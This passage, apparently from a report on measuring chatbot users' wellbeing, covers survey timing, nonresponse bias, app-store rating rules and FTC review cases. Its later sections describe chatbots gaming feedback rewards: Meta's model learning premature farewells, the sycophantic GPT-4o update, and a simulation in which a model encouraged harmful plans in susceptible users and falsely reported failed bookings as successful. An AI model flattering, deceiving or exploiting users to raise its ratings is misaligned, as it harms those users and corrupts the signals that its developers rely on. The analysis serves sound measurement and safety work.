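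Survey timing can also put two products in the wrong order. If a rival chatbot lifts the same user to 8 but the effect fades within half an hour, its end-of-chat score is one point higher than the first chatbot's. Yet it adds only 0.75 ÷ 16, or about 0.05 points, to the day's average, less than half as much as the first. A check-in at the start of a chat can instead understate wellbeing, since people who open a companion app because they feel bad would report feeling worse than they usually do.

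### Counting sessions or counting users

A prompt after every chat also gives frequent users more influence. Suppose half of an app's users chat ten times a week and always score 7, while the other half chat once a week and score 5. For every pair of users, one from each half, the app collects ten sevens and one five:

average per session = (10 × 7 + 1 × 5) / 11 = 6.8

average per user = (7 + 5) / 2 = 6.0

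The covariance formula for nonresponse bias gives the size of this gap when the number of answers per user replaces the response probability. The covariance between number of answers and score is 4.5 and the average number of answers is 5.5, so the gap is 4.5 / 5.5, or about 0.8.

The average per session is the right figure for a team that wants to know how a typical chat went. It is the wrong figure for users' wellbeing, and it can change when nobody's mood does. If the frequent users start chatting twenty times a week, it rises to 6.9. If heavy users are instead lonelier than light users, as in the 28-day ChatGPT trial, it would make users look worse off than they are.

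If the app knows who gave each answer, the analyst can correct for this by averaging each user's scores first and then averaging across users. A limit of one prompt per user per week would have the same effect here.

### How app stores time their rating requests

Apple and Google limit how often an app may request a store rating, and both publish advice on when to ask. Apple's *Ratings, reviews, and responses* advises asking when users are most likely to feel satisfied, such as when they have completed an action, level or task.

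The sample app in Apple's *Requesting App Store reviews* requests a review only from someone who has completed a three-step process at least four times, has not seen a request in the current version of the app, and pauses for a few seconds on the final screen. Apple sensibly wants to avoid interrupting people and to hear from experienced users, who can give better feedback. But someone who fails at the process three times and deletes the app never sees the request.

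If someone has not rated an app, Apple shows them the rating request at most three times in 365 days. Someone who has already rated it sees another request only if more than a year has passed and the app has a new version (Apple, *RequestReviewAction*). Within those limits, the developer chooses when to ask. Gruber (2026), who writes about Apple, quotes its design guidelines as suggesting at least a week or two between requests, and notes that users can switch the requests off for every app. Gruber also objects that a rating alert is pestering by nature. People who switch the requests off may be harsher critics than average, and if so, the setting removes harsher critics from the score.

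Google similarly restricts how often its rating card appears and advises developers to "target the best possible moment" for a request. It also tells them not to ask users anything before or alongside the card, including "Do you like the app?" An app could use such a question to send satisfied users to the store and everyone else to a private feedback form. Google's *User Ratings, Reviews, and Installs* prohibits forced pop-ups and rewards for feedback.

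An app can filter out dissatisfied users by choosing when to request a rating, much as it could by first asking whether they like the app. Suppose 60 of 100 users complete a task and would give the app 4.6 stars on average, while the 40 who fail would give it 2.5. The average for all 100 would be about 3.8, but an app that asks only after a success would record 4.6, even if all 60 responded.

Apple's *App Review Guidelines* (2025) ban custom review prompts and any manipulation of reviews. According to RevenueCat, which sells subscription tools to app developers, Apple has begun to reject apps that request a rating during onboarding, the introductory screens for new users. Some apps had collected thousands of five-star ratings from people who had not yet done anything meaningful in the app. RevenueCat suggests replacing these requests with a "happiness engine", which tracks what users do and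 asks for a rating when a positive review is most likely. Ratings collected that way would come from people who know the app, but they would still be too high.

Developers report better ratings after adding these prompts, but the evidence is thin. When Google (2020) launched its version, it published testimonials from two companies. Tokopedia reported four times as many five-star ratings, and Traveloka reported its highest rating ever within a week. An app would get more five-star ratings whenever more people rated it, and neither company described a comparison group, so the testimonials are not enough to separate the effect of timing from the effect of making it easier to answer.

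The stores' rules on public ratings do not cover when a chatbot should show a mood check-in or ask users to rate a conversation. Comparing such scores across ChatGPT, Claude and other assistants would require knowing what triggers the question in each product, what share of eligible users see it and how often it can reappear.

### Reviews that companies hid or collected too early

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has acted against companies for suppressing bad reviews and for asking for reviews too soon. The online retailer Fashion Nova used software that posted four- and five-star reviews automatically and held lower ones for approval. The FTC (2022) alleged that from late 2015 until November 2019 the company never approved any of the hundreds of thousands of reviews it held. Fashion Nova agreed to pay $4.2 million. The FTC also warned ten companies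 that manage reviews for other businesses that it is illegal to avoid collecting or publishing negative reviews.

The FTC advises marketers not to request reviews only from customers they expect to be positive. Apple's advice to ask at satisfying moments is in some tension with this. A developer could argue that Apple's advice selects moments rather than customers, and that most customers have a good moment eventually, but customers who give up before then would never be asked.

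*In the Matter of GGL Projects, Inc*, a 2024 FTC complaint, concerns when the review platform Sitejabber collected ratings. Sitejabber asked shoppers to rate their "shopping experience so far" immediately after they paid, before anything had arrived. It told potential clients that this captured customers "at their happiest". The FTC alleged that Sitejabber then presented the ratings as coming from people who had received their purchases.

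| Sitejabber client | Share of reviews from checkout | Average with them | Average without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furniture retailer | 98% | 4.72 | 2.19 |
| Window coverings retailer | 99% | 4.81 | 3.98 |
| Fashion retailer | 81% | 4.4 | 3.3 |

The furniture retailer has the largest gap, but timing explains only part of it. About four-fifths of its other reviews were unsolicited, and angry customers are probably overrepresented among them. The fashion retailer offers a fairer comparison, because about 86% of its other reviews came from verified buyers responding to a request. Its overall average of 4.4 implies that its checkout ratings averaged about 4.7, which is 1.4 stars more than its other reviews. Some of that difference may still reflect who chose to answer.

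The shoppers answered accurately and honestly. One gave top marks because ordering and payment were easy, and added that they had yet to see how the delivery and the product would compare. Sitejabber made the error by treating ratings of the checkout page as ratings of the product. A chatbot company makes the same mistake if it treats answers to "How was this chat?" as a measure of how its users' lives are going.

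The FTC finalized its order against Sitejabber in January 2025. Advertising Law Updates' *FTC Charges Consumer Review Platform With Misrepresenting Product Reviews* notes that the order required no payment and that the FTC relied on the general ban on deceptive practices because the conduct fell outside its newer rule on consumer reviews. That rule took full effect in October 2024, according to Arnold & Porter's *FTC Issues Warning Letters Over Consumer Review Rule* (2026), and in December 2025 the FTC sent warning letters to ten companies it believed might be violating it. Regulatory Oversight (2026) reports that the letters cover suppressing negative feedback and mention penalties of more than $50,000 per violation. A company that hides bad reviews therefore runs a clearer legal risk than one that asks for reviews when customers are likely to be pleased.

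### When the effect of a chat fades, and when it lasts

The example at the start of this section assumed that a chat improves someone's mood for two hours. A few trials have measured what happens to real users later.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to versions of a chatbot that ranged from cold and formal to warm and "relationship-seeking", meaning that the chatbot joked, expressed emotion and acted as though it were building a friendship. They adjusted its warmth in small steps by adding or subtracting a fixed pattern in the model's internal activity. Participants talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 89% completed the study.

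Participants reported their mood just before and after each conversation. With mood beforehand held constant, people who talked to the warm versions felt better afterward than people who talked to the cold ones, by 2.5 percentage points of the mood scale. The benefit from the warm versions shrank by 0.12 points per session. At the end of the month, the two groups did not differ in emotional health, a combined measure of depression, anxiety and general wellbeing (estimate 0.00 standard deviations, 95% interval −0.05 to 0.05). The interval rules out all but a tiny average benefit or harm. Because so few people left, attrition is also unlikely to have hidden a large one.

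The first session was an especially misleading time to ask how engaging the chatbot was. Participants then rated the warm versions 11 points higher than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the difference was 4 points. A team that surveyed only new users would have overestimated the lasting appeal of warmth almost threefold. Timing mattered less for helpfulness, which participants rated about the same for warm and cold versions throughout the month. Participants with warm versions were also sadder each week when their conversations ended, which a question about engagement would not have revealed.

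The main comparison is between warm and cold chatbots, so it cannot show whether either is better than no chatbot. Kirk and colleagues also recruited a second group who had only one conversation, but they did not randomly assign people to the two studies.

Following a chatbot's advice is another early sign of success that may not last. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial with 2,302 UK participants. Of those who discussed a personal matter with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, 75% followed its advice, but their wellbeing did not improve as a result. Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice* explains that the researchers asked about wellbeing straight after the conversation and again two weeks later. A company that judged conversations by whether users followed the advice would have counted most of these as successes.

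Other trials have found benefits that last for weeks. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) tested a single session with a chatbot that helps people rethink their beliefs about a breakup. Among the 173 people who answered a month later, distress had fallen by 9.8 points in the chatbot group and 7.3 in the control group. The chatbot's advantage was smaller than it had been at seven days, but among the 150 people who answered both surveys, both groups had kept improving. Distress fell by a further 2.6 points in the control group and 1.5 in the chatbot group, a difference that could be due to chance. The chatbot may have sped up a recovery that most people would have made anyway. If so, a survey after a year would find no effect, even though the chatbot had reduced distress for weeks.

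Some benefits may also take time to appear. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a trial of a wellbeing app for students, app users reported more positive emotion than the control group in weeks 4 and 6. Differences between the groups in loneliness and belonging also grew slightly over time. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, the estimated effect of giving up AI on loneliness was larger two weeks after the ban ended than during it.

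A good conversation can lower someone's mood at first. In *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) compare this to athletic training, which can be uncomfortable but still worthwhile. They argue that developers should judge help with personal problems by later outcomes, such as whether users regret a decision or make progress toward their goals. They acknowledge that these outcomes are harder to observe than approval at the end of a chat.

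Late questions also reach fewer people. *Living with AI Companions* surveyed 1,182 people at the start and 439 of them (37%) about a year later. Among those 439, it found that people who used companion chatbots more at the start tended to use them more at follow-up, and that this continued use was associated with slightly lower wellbeing. A team that replaces an end-of-chat prompt with a survey a year later may therefore avoid a timing error but lose respondents to attrition. It is safer to ask at both points and to ask everyone after the same interval. Hospital surveys, for example, use a fixed window after discharge.

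### Asking at random moments

Experience sampling avoids overrepresenting flattering moments by asking people how they feel at random times of day, usually through a phone. In the example at the start of this section, one random prompt in eight would arrive during the two hours after the chat, when the user's mood averages 6, and the rest would arrive when it is 5. Over many days the answers would average 5.1, the correct figure. Some studies use a simpler version. Zhao and colleagues sent short daily surveys on days without a longer questionnaire, which let them follow how much people socialized as the ban went on.

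Prompting people at random times keeps them from choosing when they are asked, but they can still choose which prompts to answer. In the mood-monitoring studies that Astill Wright and colleagues reviewed, participants who stayed in the study still missed about a third of their assessments. Suppose someone's mood is 3 for a quarter of their waking hours and 6 for the rest, an average of 5.25. If they answer 40% of prompts when their mood is low and 80% otherwise, they answer 70% overall and their recorded average is about 5.6. Weighting the sample by age or gender cannot correct this, because the bias comes from which prompts each person answers.

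Good moods may also cause missed prompts, since someone out with friends may ignore their phone. The recorded average mood would then be too low. If some people skip prompts when they are miserable and others when they are enjoying themselves, a study could find no overall link between mood and missed prompts even though many participants' averages were wrong.

Researchers cannot measure a person's mood at a prompt they missed, so they commonly check whether a low score at one prompt predicts a missed response at the next. Hull and colleagues ran a similar check on symptom questionnaires for the chatbot Ash and found no significant relationship. Symptoms of depression change slowly, so a person's last score gives some indication of their current state. The check is much weaker for experience sampling because moods can change within an hour.

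The check can fail badly for the person in the example. If their low moods are so brief that their mood at one prompt doesn't predict their mood at the next, they will miss 30% of prompts whether their previous answer was low or good. The check then finds no difference, even though they are twice as likely to answer when they feel well and their average is still 0.3 points too high.

A better check needs information about the missed moments. Researchers could ask people at the next prompt they answer how they had felt since their previous answer, although memory is unreliable and this would miss anyone who has stopped answering altogether. If users have agreed to it, a chatbot developer could also look at what they wrote around the time of a missed prompt.

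### Weighting the moments

When answers arrive more often at some moments than at others, analysts can use inverse-intensity weighting, which gives more weight to answers from moments that seldom produce one. The intensity is the expected rate of answers at a given moment, based on everything recorded up to then. The method is similar to the inverse probability weighting in the MindSpot example, which gives more weight to people who seldom answer.

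Suppose the user in the first example can log their mood whenever they like. On average they do so once a day in the two hours after the chat, at times spread evenly over those hours, and once a day in the other 14 waking hours. The first kind of entry averages 6 and the second 5, so the raw average is 5.5. The analyst corrects it in three steps:

1. Estimate the intensity from the records. Here it is 1/2 an entry per hour after a chat and 1/14 an entry per hour at other times.
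2. Weight each entry by one divided by the intensity, which gives 2 for entries soon after a chat and 14 for the rest.
3. Take the weighted average: (2 × 6 + 14 × 5) / 16 = 5.125.

This is the user's true average for the day. In practice the intensity would depend on more than the time since the last chat, so an analyst would typically fit a model that includes the hour, the user's previous scores and how often they use the app.

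The method assumes that, among moments with the same recorded history, the chance of an answer does not depend on how the user feels right then. This is the missing-at-random (MAR) assumption applied to moments. It fails for the person with brief low moods. If nothing in the record distinguishes their bad hours from their good ones, every answer gets the same weight and the average stays at 5.6.

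Inverse-intensity weighting also fails when some moments have no chance of producing an answer. If an app asks only at the end of a chat, every answer in the first example is a 7, so the weighted average is 7 rather than 5.1, whatever the weights. Moments with a very small chance of an answer cause a milder problem, because their large weights make the estimate unstable. Users who are gradually leaving the app cause the same instability, and once they have left there are no later answers to weight.

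Unlike most researchers, app developers write the rule that decides when a prompt appears, so they know exactly how likely it was to appear at any moment and need to estimate only the chance that the user answered. They can also change the rule. If a team sent even one prompt in twenty at a random waking hour, to all users and not only those who had just finished a chat, every part of the waking day would have some chance of being represented. A large gap between those answers and the end-of-chat ratings would suggest that the usual score depends heavily on when users are asked. The team would need to keep the random prompts outside the control of any automated system optimized to raise the score, since it could otherwise learn to send them when users are likely to give higher ratings.

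## Chatbots trained on the reactions users chose to give

A company can also raise a score by training its chatbot to write replies that users rate highly. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which the chatbot writes several replies to a prompt, a scoring rule called the reward rates them, and training makes the higher-rated kinds of reply more likely. If the reward is based on ratings that users volunteer, the chatbot learns from the few people who react and the moments when they do.

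### Meta's training on hearts

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained versions of the Meta AI chatbot to attract "love" reactions, which users give by pressing and holding a reply and choosing a heart. About 0.1% of the chatbot's messages received one.

The team chose hearts over thumbs because hearts better predicted whether new users would come back. When the share of replies that people hearted on their first day was ten percentage points higher, their odds of being active in the second week were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. Both figures measure retention, which is a poor guide to wellbeing. People who give hearts on their first day may also already like chatbots more.

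The researchers turned hearts into a reward in three steps:

1. They collected a million replies from real conversations, each with up to ten earlier turns. Hearts are so rare that the team oversampled them until they made up 10% of the examples.
2. They labeled each reply 1 if it had a heart and 0 if it did not, and trained a small language model, P[Love], to predict the label. A reply that someone liked in silence therefore counted the same as one that someone hated.
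3. They trained a larger chatbot on P[Love] together with two other rewards, for helpfulness and safety, which came from the judgments of paid annotators.

P[Love]'s average score predicted the change in hearts during live tests well, with a correlation of 0.95 across ten earlier versions of the chatbot. But P[Love] was poor at distinguishing factual replies from false ones, and it sometimes penalized justified refusals.

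Meta then randomly assigned users to a baseline version with no weight on P[Love], a "moderate" version or an "aggressive" one. Each version answered at least a million prompts. The helpfulness and safety figures below come from fixed sets of test prompts.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on P[Love] | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Hearts per million messages | about 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
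| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The two trained versions also ended replies with a follow-up question about half as often as the baseline. In one example, a user said hello and the chatbot answered that it had been nice chatting. When users typed gibberish, the aggressive version sometimes said goodbye turn after turn.

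In another example, more relevant to wellbeing, a user said that their day was going badly. Both versions offered to talk, but the baseline ended by asking what was on the user's mind, while the trained version ended with reassurance and a list of resources. The list may help some people, but a chatbot that asks fewer questions gives unhappy users fewer openings to say what is wrong.

The chatbot had learned to produce farewells because people often give a heart as they leave. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart. But if the same ratio held in the live test, raising the share of "bye" messages from 0.72% to 2.8% would have increased hearts by only about 2%, and the actual increase was 28%. Most of it must have come from other changes, such as a more cheerful tone or closing lines like "have a wonderful day".

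### What the extra hearts measure

Because Meta assigned users at random, the training very probably caused the higher rate of hearts. The evidence is much stronger for the aggressive version than for the moderate one. Han and colleagues calculated their margins of error as if every prompt came from a different person, but some people give many hearts and most give none, so the true margins are wider. The moderate version's gain would no longer be statistically significant if the variance were 17% larger than they assumed, but the aggressive version's gain would still be significant if it were eight times as large.

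It is much less clear that users felt better. The score counts hearts per message, so it can rise because people send fewer messages. If a conversation with one heart ends after eight messages instead of ten because the chatbot says goodbye sooner, the score rises by 25%. Han and colleagues do not report hearts per user, so their figures do not show how much this contributed to the increase.

The gains were largest in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where hearts were already common. If the warmer versions led people to have more of these conversations, the overall rate would have risen partly because these conversations made up a larger share of the total.

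Meta could have distinguished the main explanations with data that a live test can collect:

| Why hearts might increase | What would test it |
|---|---|
| Users feel better | Wellbeing questions, weeks later, to a random sample of everyone assigned to each version, including people who have left |
| Users give hearts more readily | Reactions to an identical reply inserted into conversations with every version |
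| Different users or conversations supply the reactions | Hearts and messages per assigned user, and the share of users who react at all, for each type of conversation |

The identical reply would need to appear at a similar point in the conversation in each version, because people react more at the end.

### Meta's later practice

Another Meta team has since decided against using such reactions as a direct reward. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe 15 versions of a model that plays characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They trained models to predict hearts, thumbs, written feedback and whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes. They found several problems:

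- Users often skipped the thumbs-up when the chatbot asked a clarifying question and gave it to the final answer instead. A reward based on thumbs therefore favored long answers over questions.
- Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery and good wishes are common.
- The ratio of positive to negative reactions differed greatly between uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation. A reward model could predict reactions by recognizing the use, without judging the reply.
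- The reward models gave too much weight to how satisfied the user had seemed earlier in the conversation.

Nie and colleagues give no figures for these biases, but the first two fit what happened in the experiment with hearts. The team now uses predicted thumbs-up and predicted continuation only as extra scores when ranking candidate replies to use as training examples. Its main reward comes from trained annotators who compare replies.

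This reduces the influence of users who happen to react, but it does not make wellbeing the goal. The annotators judge which reply is more engaging, and Meta judges each new version by how much people use it. One of its two measures, "engagement depth", averages only over people who used the chatbot during the test week. Suppose 60 of 100 users chat that week, 40 of them ten times each and 20 of them once, for an average of 7 chats. If a new version drives away ten of the light users, the average rises to 8.2 although nobody chats more.

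Meta's other measure, "engagement breadth", includes everyone assigned to a version. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch improved both measures, so most of the gains in depth probably did not come from light users leaving.

The exception, version 12, shows what can happen when a chatbot is optimized too heavily for a reward. A reward model trained on user conversations preferred version 12's replies to the previous version's 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50% to 65%. In the live test, however, breadth hardly changed and depth fell by 2.9%. The team now tries to keep that preference rate below 65% because it believes higher rates mean the chatbot is exploiting the reward model's errors.

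### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that flattered users, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company began to withdraw it three days after completing the release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and newer training data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check.

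OpenAI's explanation is plausible, since the company also says that user ratings can favor agreeable replies. But its account does not isolate the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down reward, because it includes no comparison with the same model trained without that reward.

Before release, OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users and looked at their thumbs ratings, their preferences between paired replies and how much they used it. These users seemed to like it. But a model that has learned to attract thumbs-up should do well on a test that counts them, whether or not it helps anyone, so the test was not an independent check. OpenAI's other release tests did not measure flattery. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' reactions, and later called this the wrong decision.

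User feedback also helped reveal the mistake. OpenAI monitored feedback and other signals for two days after the release, and by that Sunday it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. A thumbs-down usually means something has gone wrong, so ratings can be a useful warning even when they make a poor training target.

OpenAI said it would add tests for flattery, give expert testers more influence and block releases over bad behavior even when user tests look good. It also planned an early trial phase for people who want to give feedback. The trial could expose problems sooner, but people who volunteer to comment on a new model may differ from those who never rate anything.

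OpenAI said in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would now "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". That change could correct for praise that fades after a conversation, but it would still miss users who had left unless OpenAI contacted them.

### Simulated users who reward bad advice

Five months before the GPT-4o update, a simulation showed how training on user ratings could harm a small group of users while most users noticed nothing. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model its developer had trained to be safe. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. In each round, the researchers trained the chatbot to imitate conversations with especially good ratings and avoid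 those with especially bad ones, then collected new conversations.

The experiments covered therapy-style chats, travel bookings, advice about risky choices, and politics. In the therapy chats, users wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs or steal, and gave good ratings to a chatbot that encouraged them. In the booking chats, the booking tool always failed, but users could not see this. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot had learned to encourage the harmful plans and to tell users that their bookings had gone through.

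The researchers then made only some of the therapy users susceptible, with descriptions implying that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The other users were independent and did not reward harmful encouragement. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behavior in them while still giving the others appropriate advice. The result also held when the susceptible users were not described as gullible.

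Such behavior is hard to detect from an average. If a chatbot gave harmful advice in every conversation with the susceptible 2% of users and in no others, a check of 100 random conversations would find about two cases. A general test that included no susceptible users might find none. On standard tests of flattery and toxic language, the chatbot trained with 2% susceptible users scored about the same as the original model.

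Adding ordinary safety examples did little to reduce the harmful behavior, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the data often helped more, but in the booking setting it led the chatbot to stop lying about bookings and instead try to talk customers out of traveling.

The simulation shows that a chatbot can learn through training to identify and exploit users who reward harmful advice. It doesn't show how many such users exist, because the researchers wrote that behavior into the simulation. The conversations also lasted only one or two exchanges, so no simulated user could follow the advice for a month, regret it and stop giving feedback.

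When ratings are voluntary, a small group's influence depends on how often its members respond. If susceptible users made up 2% of all users and rated ten times as often as everyone else, they would supply about 17% of the ratings. If they rated replies they enjoyed but stopped rating once the advice had hurt them, the training data would include their praise but no later complaints.

### Evidence from real thumbs

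Some real users reward replies that may be bad for them. In *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), researchers from Anthropic and two other institutions used automated classifiers to look for conversations in which Claude might distort a user's beliefs, replace their moral judgment or take over personal decisions. Among conversations that users chose to rate, those with a moderate or severe risk of this kind got a thumbs-up more often than the baseline.

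In a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations, only 0.076% had a severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs. In some of these, Claude confirmed users' stories of being watched and persecuted. Other users sent personal messages that Claude had written and later said they regretted it. Sharma and colleagues point out that people can regret following advice without returning to say so, which means chat records will miss some of the harm.

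The study makes the assumption behind the simulation more credible, but it does not show that training on thumbs ratings caused the risky replies. People who want confirmation may both steer a conversation toward it and rate it highly. The comparison also does not measure how people felt in conversations they did not rate. The share of risky conversations in the feedback data rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues caution that the people giving feedback may have changed.

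### Allowing for silence in the reward

Two papers from 2026 try to correct for selective feedback with a statistical model. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, train a reward on actions such as copying a reply. Unlike the team that built P[Love], they do not treat silence as dislike. For each prompt and reply, their method estimates two quantities:

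chance of a copy = chance that the user likes the reply × chance that the user acts on it

People often copy a good factual answer but seldom copy a comforting message, so the probability that a user copies a reply they like should be lower for comforting messages. When nobody copies a reply, the method divides the case among three possibilities: the user liked it but did not copy it, disliked it but would have copied a good reply, or disliked it and would not have copied any reply.

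As with positive ratings on eBay, the records show only how often users like a reply multiplied by how often they copy the ones they like. If users copy 12% of replies, they might like 30% and copy 40% of those, or like 60% and copy 20% of those. Wang and colleagues prove that their training objective is unbiased if the probabilities they estimate for these possibilities are correct, but researchers cannot check this from the copies alone. The method did well in their experiments, in which they took three datasets with known ratings and hid some of the ratings according to a rule they had chosen.

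In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) estimate a chatbot's quality from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They assume that dissatisfied users are more likely to respond, the opposite of the assumption in the 1,000-user example. In their main simulation, 62.5% of replies were good but only 26.2% of ratings were positive. Models with little outside information gave estimates of the share of good replies between 30% and 85%. A model that assumed typical response rates of about 7% for satisfied users and two and a half times that for dissatisfied users gave an estimate of 54.8% (95% interval 37.6% to 72.0%).

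That is a large improvement, but the test favored the method because the simulation drew satisfied users' response rates from a range centered on 7%, the figure the model assumed. When satisfied and dissatisfied users were equally likely to respond, the model missed the true figure by 12.5 percentage points, while the plain average missed it by only 2.5.

Morandi and Viswanathan say that any company can get the necessary figures from its own feedback. But counts of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings alone do not show how often satisfied users respond.

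Correcting for nonresponse bias in the wrong direction can make an estimate less accurate. Suppose 60% of a companion app's users are satisfied, and they are twice as likely as dissatisfied users to rate it. Then 75% of the ratings would be positive. If the developer corrected this figure by assuming that dissatisfied users were two and a half times as likely to respond, the estimate would rise to about 88%, even further from the true 60%.

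A more ambitious change would be to reward later wellbeing. Anderson and colleagues propose asking users who opt in how they are doing days or weeks after a conversation. Developers would first use the answers to evaluate their chatbots. Once they had validated the questions, they would train the chatbots on the answers. Since these answers would be sparse, developers could also train a model to predict a conversation's eventual outcome from its early turns, or reward features of a reply that psychologists associate with wellbeing.

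Anderson and colleagues accept that the answers may be biased. A model trained on these answers would learn from the people still willing to reply weeks later and apply what it learned to everyone else. Before using the answers as a reward, a developer could follow up with a random sample of the people who did not reply and check whether the chatbot had helped them too.

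## How an optimizer can raise the score without helping users

Meta's figures do not show how much of the rise in hearts came from happier users and how much from a change in who reacted. A hypothetical example can separate the two because everyone's feelings are known.

An optimizer is any process that changes an AI system to raise a score, such as a training run, an automatic choice between versions or a product team's experiments. The 1,000-user app from earlier has 400 thriving users at 8 out of 10, 400 steady users at 6 and 200 deteriorating users at 3. At first 20% of each group answers the mood question, so the score is correct, but then an update changes who answers.

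| | Before | After, if nobody feels different | After, if deteriorating users fall from 3 to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thriving users who answer | 20% | 30% | 30% |
| Steady users who answer | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Deteriorating users who answer | 20% | 5% | 5% |
| Overall response rate | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| Score | 6.2 | 7.0 | 6.95 |
| True mean | 6.2 | 6.2 | 6.0 |

In the last column, the update has harmed a fifth of the users and helped nobody, yet the score has risen by three-quarters of a point. The overall response rate has also risen slightly, so monitoring it would not reveal the harm. A team would have to compare response rates between groups, which it can do only if its records distinguish them.

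### Splitting the change in two

Write w for a group's share of the answers before the update and y for its score, and w′ and y′ for the same quantities afterward. The score goes from the sum of w × y to the sum of w′ × y′. Adding and subtracting the sum of w × y′ splits the difference into two parts:

change in score = sum of w × (y′ − y) + sum of (w′ − w) × y′

The first part is the real change among the people who answered before. It is −0.20, because deteriorating users gave 20% of the earlier answers and each lost a point. The second part is the composition effect, which comes from different people answering. Thriving users' share of the answers rises from 40% to 57%, while steady users' share falls from 40% to 38% and deteriorating users' share from 20% to 5%. At the new scores of 8, 6 and 2, these shifts add 0.95. The two parts sum to the observed rise of 0.75.

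Another version of the split uses the new shares to measure the real change. It gives −0.05 for the real change and +0.80 for the change in who responded. The arithmetic is equally valid, but it measures the harm among the later respondents, who mostly escaped it. The first version is better here because the earlier respondents were a fair sample of all users. If they had not been, its estimate of the real change would be skewed.

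Neither version can be calculated from the answers alone. The first requires new scores from everyone who answered before, including the deteriorating users who have since stopped answering. Comparing only people who answered both times can understate the decline. Suppose all the thriving and steady users who answered before do so again, along with 10 of the 40 deteriorating users. The average among these 170 people falls by 0.06, less than a third of the true decline.

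The shift also reduces how much the optimizer can raise the score by helping deteriorating users. Lifting every such user by one point would have raised the score by 0.20 before the update but would raise it by only 0.05 afterward, because a group's influence on the score equals its share of the answers.

### Losing users and choosing moments

Attrition can produce a similar rise even when every group responds at the same rate. If half the deteriorating users leave and 20% of each remaining group answers, the score is 6.56. If the people who left feel as they did before, the average for the original 1,000 is still 6.2. A company would probably notice if a stable product lost a tenth of its users, but could easily miss the same loss in a product that gains new users every week.

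A third way to raise the score is to change when the app asks, which works even if the same people answer. For example, each user's mood might be one point above their own average half the time and one point below it the other half. Randomly timed prompts would then give a score of 6.2, while prompts sent only during the better half would give 7.2, with the same 200 people answering honestly in both cases. The split above would count the extra point as real change because the same people report feeling better. To classify it correctly, the analyst has to treat good and bad moments as separate groups.

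A chatbot can influence survey timing even without access to the code that sends the survey prompts. When a check-in appears at the end of each chat, anything that affects when chats end, including farewells like those of Meta's chatbot, also affects when people answer.

The routes can also combine. If half the deteriorating users left, the remaining groups had response rates of 30%, 20% and 5%, and the app surveyed users only at good moments, the score would be about 8.1 without anyone feeling better.

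### What to count when an answer is missing

Anyone who uses wellbeing feedback as a reward has to decide what a missing answer is worth. Here are the results of five rules in the same example:

| Rule | Before | After, if nobody feels different | After, if deteriorating users feel worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave missing answers out | 6.2 | 7.0 | 6.95 |
| Count each as 0 | 1.24 | 1.47 | 1.46 |
| Count each as 6.2, the usual score | 6.2 | 6.37 | 6.36 |
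| Weight answers by the old response rates | 6.2 | 7.35 | 7.30 |
| Weight answers by each group's new response rate | 6.2 | 6.2 | 6.0 |

The first four rules reward the update even when it does harm. Counting silence as zero seems strict, but it mainly changes which users are worth influencing. If a missing answer counts as a fixed score c, p is a user's response probability and y is the score that user would give, then:

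average reward = c + average(p × (y − c))

An optimizer therefore raises the reward by encouraging answers from people who would score above c and discouraging answers from people who would score below it. With c at zero, silencing an unhappy user never raises the reward. An update that only silenced unhappy users would lower it from 1.24 to 1.15, although the average among respondents would rise to about 6.8. But in the example, extra answers from thriving users add 0.32, which more than offsets the 0.09 lost from fewer answers by deteriorating users.

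Leaving missing answers out of training often introduces bias. Many reinforcement learning methods compare each reward with a typical one and strengthen the replies that beat it. A reply with no rating then changes nothing, just as if it had earned a typical rating. Training therefore treats a reply more favorably when a dissatisfied user leaves it unrated than when that user gives it a low rating.

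Weighting works if the weights reflect response rates after the update. The fourth rule multiplies every answer by five, because one in five users responded before the update, and divides the total by 1,000 users. It does worse than no correction because it counts each additional answer from a thriving user as five more thriving users. The last rule gives the right result, but it requires records that identify the groups and new estimates after each update.

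Users who have left pose the same problem. In the attrition example, excluding them raises the score from 6.2 to 6.56, while counting them as zero lowers the reward from 1.24 to 1.18.

### Which kinds of optimization respond

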